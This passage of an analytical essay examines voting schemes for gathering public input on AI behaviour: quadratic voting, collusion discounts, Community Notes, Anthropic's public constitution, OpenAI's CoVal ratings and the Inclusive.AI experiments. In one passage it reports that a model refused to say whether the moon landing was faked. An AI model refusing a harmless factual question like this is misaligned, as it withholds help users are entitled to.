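A gentler option is to weight each person by the square root of the number of ratings they submit. The five who rated X ten times would each have a weight of 3.2, and "yes" would win by 60 to 51. This is quadratic voting with clicks as the currency, since casting n votes takes n² clicks. It gives some weight to repeated effort, but people with more spare time still have an advantage. It also depends on identity checks, because one person clicking once from each of ten accounts would get a weight of ten.

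Limits could do harm if they also reduced what a company learns from its most active users. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, asked AI models to improve answers that real users had complained about. The stronger model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without seeing the complaint and in 89% with it. For a smaller model, the figures were 26% and 53%. These numbers are approximate, because another model judged whether each revision solved the problem, and its judgments matched those of a human check only weakly.

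Any limit should therefore apply to a person's say over questions like X, and not to the number of faults she can report.

A company that uses an AI judge to filter out bad feedback might also discard the complaints that would help its models most. In some cases, the stronger model solved the user's problem only when it could see the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed an AI judge the revisions written with and without the complaint in these cases, and only 34% of the time did it prefer the one that solved the problem.

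### Discounts for people who vote alike

Another approach is to give less weight to people who usually vote the same way. Community Notes, a system on the social network X, adds user-written explanations to misleading posts. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) explains that the system publishes a note only if users who tend to disagree with each other both support it. A thousand accounts with the same voting history therefore can't get a note published on their own.

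A coordinated group can still get around a requirement for agreement between opposing sides. *Gaming Consensus* shows that such a group can fake that agreement, although the analysis covers only the core of the system, not the additional protections the network uses. Requiring broad agreement also gives a determined minority something close to a veto. In simulations, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found that about 20% of raters, working together, could block every helpful note with a particular slant and leave other notes unaffected.

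The method could help a company find principles that people with opposing views both accept. But the sixty and the forty disagree on Question X, so neither answer would pass, and the company would presumably leave the assistant as it was.

Later work on quadratic funding and voting applies discounts to the count itself. *New Online Communities* (2023) describes a version by Miller, Weyl and Erichsen that is meant to eliminate the influence of false identities. A simple discount of this kind would add up the credits a group spends on a question and treat them as one person's. The table shows the effect on a quadratic ballot.

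| Who spends credits on X | Votes without the discount | Votes with the discount |
|---|---|---|
| Maya and Leo, 50 each as part of a trade | 14 | 10 |
| Two friends who both care only about X, 100 each | 20 | 14 |
| One person with ten accounts, 100 each | 100 | 32 |
| The forty, 90 each | 380 | 60 |

The discount exactly cancels the gain from Maya and Leo's trade. It reduces the gain from false accounts without removing it, and it also penalizes two friends who care about the same thing but have made no deal.

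The effect on the forty is more serious. If they all belong to one congregation and the company treats them as a group, they have 60 votes, while the sixty, whom the company sees as unrelated individuals, keep their 190 and win. If the company treated the sixty as a group too, they would have only 24 votes and "no" would win. The result on X would depend on which people the company considers a group.

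Voting records can't show whether similar votes come from many people or from one person with many accounts. Forty worshippers who share a faith, or forty disabled users who need the same voice feature, may vote just like one person with forty accounts. Someone running false accounts can make them disagree on minor questions to look independent, while the worshippers have no reason to disguise their agreement. Giving similar votes less weight might therefore mainly penalize honest people.

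*A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* notes a tension between building communities and deterring collusion. Commenters on *quadratic voting and collusion* debated the same issue. One asked why a deal between groups to support each other's causes should count as collusion, and compared it to the alliance between the Teamsters union and the civil rights movement. Another replied that quadratic voting is supposed to measure how much people care, and that spreading votes among friends to avoid the rising price of extra votes defeats that purpose.

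Both have a point. If the Teamsters came to care about civil rights, they were voting on a real preference. If they supported the cause only in return for help with their own, their votes on a quadratic ballot would make them seem to care more about it than they did. Under ordinary majority voting, such trades can be the only way for a minority's strong feelings to count, as when the forty traded votes on Z for votes on X. With voice credits, people can already show how strongly they feel, so a trade gives organized people more influence than others who care just as much.

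That is a good reason to discourage vote trading on a quadratic ballot, but not to reduce the votes of everyone who agrees. A company could instead check identities when accounts vote in unusually similar ways. If the forty accounts belong to forty people, each person should keep their full vote.

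## What trials of public input on AI behaviour have found

A company that chooses its participants is less exposed to campaigns and false accounts than one that lets anyone respond. Anthropic and OpenAI have each recruited about a thousand people and asked them how AI models should behave. Neither company simply took a majority vote to combine the answers. Academic researchers have also randomly assigned people to different ballots on AI questions, which makes it possible to check whether the ballot changed the result.

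### A constitution from about 1,000 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, to produce a constitution, or list of principles, for a language model. They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, because these people had given confused answers in a pilot.

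Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. They cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates and anything nonsensical, offensive, unclear or irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

Each person had one vote per statement and no way to show how much it mattered to them. But the researchers didn't rank the statements by total votes. Polis sorts participants into groups that tend to vote alike, and here it found two. (Huang and colleagues give their sizes as 708 and 386, although these add up to more than 1,002.) It then calculates a score called group-aware consensus:

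score = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)

Suppose 90% of all participants support each of two statements. The first has the support of 90% of each group, so it scores 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The second has the support of everyone in the larger group but only 72% of the smaller one, so it scores 0.72. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the first would enter the constitution.

The score gives the two groups equal weight, even though one is much larger. When a statement is equally popular in both, a member of the smaller group therefore has about 1.8 times as much influence as a member of the larger one. This weighting is meant to prevent a tyranny of the majority. Members of the smaller group get the extra influence regardless of how strongly they feel.

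If Polis put the sixty and the forty from the running example into separate groups, neither answer to X would pass, as under Community Notes. The same would happen on Y, although the forty hardly care about it.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". This is accurate in that a large enough majority could override objectors, however strongly they felt. But a bare majority was never enough, since even a statement with unanimous support in one group needed support from 72% of the other.

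The researchers based the cut-off more on training needs than on democratic theory. Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They wanted the two documents to be about the same length so that training would work equally well with both. They also merged similar statements, so an idea that fifty people submitted would appear only once. Anthropic's constitution was more repetitive and used the word "harmless" six times.

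Participants agreed on most statements. On the median statement, the split was equivalent to about seven votes to one. A simple ranking by total support would probably have selected many of the same statements, so the consultation was a weak test of how to protect a minority.

One principle that came out of the trial is that responses should be adaptable and accessible to people with disabilities. This group had a great deal at stake and got what it needed without extra votes, because other people agreed. Adding up how strongly people feel would be more useful to a minority whose wishes the majority doesn't share.

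Anthropic then trained one model on the public constitution and another on the company's own constitution, keeping everything else the same. The two did about equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that the landing was real, whereas the other model refused to answer. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how faithfully either model followed its constitution. They also left the model to settle conflicts between principles, and people with strong preferences might care most about those conflicts.

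In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) propose another way to generate constitutions, but they still consider it unclear how to determine one fairly with input from many people.

### OpenAI's rankings and ratings

OODA Loop reported that OpenAI's grants for democratic experiments led to a new Collective Alignment team. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the team's survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ and ranked four possible answers to each.

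OpenAI compared participants' rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants hadn't read the Spec, so a reasoning model ranked the same answers according to it. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

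Like ordinary comparisons, these rankings did not record how strongly people held their preferences. A person who completed 20 prompts supplied four times as many rankings as someone who completed five, but nobody could rank the same prompt repeatedly to gain influence over it.

OpenAI had human researchers and AI models draft changes to the Spec that would bring it closer to these rankings. Its internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. They also considered risks that participants couldn't see from a single prompt, such as whether a more permissive rule would help someone manipulate voters on a large scale. This is a reasonable thing to check, but it means that the public's input was only advisory. OpenAI concentrated on preferences that people shared and left disagreements for later research. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected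 what they had meant.

The same participants also gave ratings that did record intensity, and OpenAI published these in January 2026. For each prompt, people rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*). A positive number meant that the answer should meet the criterion, a negative number meant that it should not, and the size of the number showed how much the person cared. People could also write and rate their own criteria, which other participants didn't see.

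To score an answer, the researchers add up the contributions of all the criteria it meets. Each criterion contributes

(average rating) × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

The result is then a share of the highest score any answer could achieve. Because the formula uses the fourth root of the number of raters, each extra rater adds less weight than the one before. If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 5, it contributes 5 × 2, or 10, the same as a criterion that one person writes and rates at 10.

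Duplicates can have an even larger effect. If ten people each write the same criterion and rate it at 10, their criteria contribute 100 in total, compared with about 18 for a single criterion with the same ten ratings. A campaign could exploit this by asking its supporters to write their own versions of a demand instead of rating an existing one. Anthropic's researchers avoided the problem by merging similar statements.

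Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version that merges duplicates and keeps up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict. They acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among their participants. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list included a request for relevant Islamic context and another to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, but the short list includes neither.

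To test the scores, the researchers asked 982 people, including 685 from the original study, to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The full version matched the crowd's combined ranking on 75% of pairs, and the short version, which counts its remaining criteria equally, matched it on 76%. The detailed weights therefore added little once the researchers had used the ratings to choose the criteria.

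People could exaggerate these ratings as easily as those on the earlier 1-to-3 scale, but they have little reason to do so while OpenAI uses the scores only for research.

### Two experiments with quadratic ballots

Neither company compared ways of voting. University researchers did so in two experiments on Inclusive.AI, a platform they built with one of OpenAI's grants. Participants discussed an AI system's output with a chatbot and with each other, then used digital tokens to vote on how developers should change the system.

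Sharma, Kwon and colleagues recruited 183 people for *Inclusive.AI*, including people with visual impairments and people from the Global South, mainly South Asia. The topic was stereotypes in AI-generated images. Participants saw a picture that OpenAI's DALL·E had made from the prompt "A nurse is helping a CEO" and discussed whether it should look different. Many in both the United States and the Global South didn't object to every stereotype. Some thought it reasonable to show a nurse as a woman because most nurses are women, though they wanted several pictures to choose from.

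Sharma, Potter and colleagues, in *Aligning AI with Public Values*, asked 114 people in the United States about GPT-4's description of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate. Some participants complained that the description missed the hostility between the speakers, while others wanted it to check the candidates' claims.

Both experiments assigned people at random to one of four voting conditions. Half used a quadratic ballot, with tokens as voice credits. The rest used a weighted ballot, called "ranked" in the image experiment, and divided their tokens among the options at one token per vote. Within each half, everyone in some groups received the same number of tokens, while in other groups 20% of the people received 80% of the tokens, to represent the influence of early adopters.

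Suppose a hundred people share 10,000 tokens under the 20/80 split, so that twenty people get 400 tokens each and eighty get 25 each. On a weighted ballot, each person in the favoured group has 16 times as many votes as each person outside it, and the group holds 80% of the votes. On a quadratic ballot, if everyone puts all their tokens on one option, the favoured people cast 20 votes each and the others cast 5. The ratio falls to 4 to 1, and the favoured group's share of the votes falls to half.

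The experiment also can't show how people would react to giving more votes to those with more at stake, because it gave the extra tokens to supposed early adopters. Sharma, Kwon and colleagues discuss Be My Eyes, an app for blind people whose AI feature caused an outcry when it wouldn't describe people in pictures. They suggest giving underrepresented groups extra voting power on some proposals, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey might support when those groups have more to gain or lose.

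### Whether the ballot changed the result

The image experiment offered four options: keep the current model, use additional information about the user, track and apply the user's preferences, or let requests include specific flags or tags. The next table shows the average share of tokens people gave to each option. It covers only the 102 participants in the first round.

| Ballot and tokens | People | Keep current model | Use more user information | Track preferences | Add flags or tags |
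|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal | 26 | 16.3% | 16.0% | 32.2% | 25.8% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 24 | 9.0% | 14.9% | 33.6% | 26.5% |
| Weighted, equal | 27 | 14.8% | 25.5% | 32.0% | 21.0% |
| Weighted, 20/80 | 25 | 11.3% | 28.0% | 30.1% | 23.4% |

The rows add up to less than 100%, perhaps because some people left tokens unspent.

Sharma and colleagues state that different voting arrangements led to different winning options. The table doesn't support this, since tracking preferences came first in all four groups. Only second place changed, going to flags or tags on the quadratic ballots and to additional user information on the weighted ones.

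The official vote counts can differ from the averages because they give more influence to people with more tokens and, on quadratic ballots, use the square roots of the tokens. A different option could therefore have won in some groups, or among the 81 people in the second round. The averages and the count should agree for the weighted ballot with equal tokens, and tracking preferences won on that ballot.

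The type of ballot did appear to affect how people divided their tokens. Those with quadratic ballots gave 11 percentage points less to additional user information, and the overall difference between the ballots was statistically significant. That difference was no longer significant when the researchers allowed the ballot's effect to depend on how they had distributed the tokens to participants. The token distribution had no significant effect in this group. Sharma and colleagues report a significant effect among blind participants, but their p-value of 0.08 is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

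Even a clear difference in tokens would be hard to interpret, because tokens convert to votes differently on the two ballots. Someone with 100 tokens who wants to give one option twice as many votes as another would divide them 67 to 33 on a weighted ballot. On a quadratic ballot, the same person with the same opinion would divide them 80 to 20, which gives about 9 votes and 4.5.

In the video experiment, the four options came in the same order in every group.

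| Ballot and tokens | People | Keep current model | More specific facts | User feedback loop | Analyse speakers' emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal | 29 | 8.1% | 43.0% | 15.2% | 26.0% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 30 | 11.9% | 32.7% | 21.9% | 30.8% |
| Weighted, equal | 27 | 11.9% | 39.4% | 19.0% | 29.3% |
| Weighted, 20/80 | 28 | 14.0% | 40.4% | 18.8% | 24.2% |

"More specific facts" always came first, although its lead fell to two points in one group. Sharma and colleagues nevertheless conclude that voting methods significantly influenced outcomes. They also think early adopters narrowed the gap between analysing emotions and adding a feedback loop. On the weighted ballots, the share for analysing emotions was about 5 points lower with the 20/80 split. But each group had fewer than 30 people and their opinions varied widely, so the standard error of that difference is about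 6 points and the difference could easily be due to chance.

Republicans seemed less keen than Democrats on more specific facts and keener on a feedback loop, but neither difference was statistically significant, and only about 25 participants were Republicans.

The choice of ballot may still matter, despite the results in these tables. Each Inclusive.AI ballot had only one question, so it could record how people compared the four options but not how much the subject as a whole mattered to them. The experiments also didn't measure intensity separately, so the results can't show whether any option had a small group of passionate supporters whom a majority would have outvoted.

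The experiment also didn't test equal weighting, with one vote per person. Both of its ballots let people divide a budget, so it compared only two ways of converting a budget into votes. In a longer version of the video paper, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024) write that quadratic voting gave marginalized people significantly more influence than one person, one vote would have, but the experiment couldn't have shown this.

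### Whether participants found the process fair

People generally enjoyed taking part. In the image experiment, participants rated the experience 6.2 out of 7 on average and their trust in the process 5.8. One called the quadratic ballot "one of the fairest voting and decision-making experiences I can recall".

The comparison between ballots was less clear. People who used quadratic ballots rated the voting method 0.39 points fairer on a five-point scale, a statistically significant difference. But on questions based on Varieties of Democracy, a project that measures how democratic countries are, quadratic voting scored significantly lower for civil liberties and participatory democracy, by about 0.2 points each. It scored higher on political equality and lower on liberal democracy, but neither difference was significant. The researchers tested more than twenty ratings, so about one in each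 comparison would be expected to look significant by chance.

Some of the results are hard to interpret because the coefficients don't seem to match the text. Sharma and colleagues write that people with quadratic ballots thought the process was better at maintaining order, but report a coefficient of −0.33, which would normally mean they thought it was worse. They also write that equal tokens made the process seem more decisive, but report a coefficient of −0.43. The wording of the question may explain this second mismatch. The question in the video experiment was whether the process was "indecisive", and if the earlier questionnaire used the same wording, a lower rating would mean a more decisive process. The question about order is worded positively, so this can't explain the first mismatch.

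In the video experiment, average satisfaction was lowest for quadratic voting with equal tokens (3.89 out of 5) and highest for quadratic voting with the 20/80 split (4.17), with both weighted groups in between. The lowest-rated combination is the one that looks fairest in theory, although all four ratings were close. People worried less about unexpected outcomes when they had quadratic ballots or equal tokens, and the two together had an especially strong effect. Sharma and colleagues say in their summary that quadratic voting made the process feel more politically equal, but their figures for political equality concern the distribution of tokens.

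Equal tokens had the larger and more consistent effect on people's sense of fairness. They raised ratings of political equality by 0.81 points in the video experiment and lowered the expectation of surprising outcomes by nearly a point in the image experiment. This fits Christiano's view that people want to see that they have equal shares of influence. The result doesn't favour ordinary votes over voice credits, because both give everyone an equal share.

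A harder test of fairness is whether people accept a result they didn't vote for. The Inclusive.AI averages don't show this, because they combine people who got their way with people who didn't. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) come closer to testing this in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They asked 500 Americans which values should guide a chatbot and which of those values were wiser than others. Afterwards, 89% thought the result was fair, even if the group hadn't voted their own value the wisest. But the trial had no control group that used another method, so some of the approval may reflect that people liked being asked.

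Participants also cared whether anyone would act on their votes. Several people in the Inclusive.AI experiments doubted that developers would do so, and one worried that developers would find it too much work to meet disabled people's needs. No one retrained a model on the results of either experiment. Anthropic trained a model on its public constitution, but it used only one method of counting votes, so its trial can't show whether another method would have produced a different assistant.
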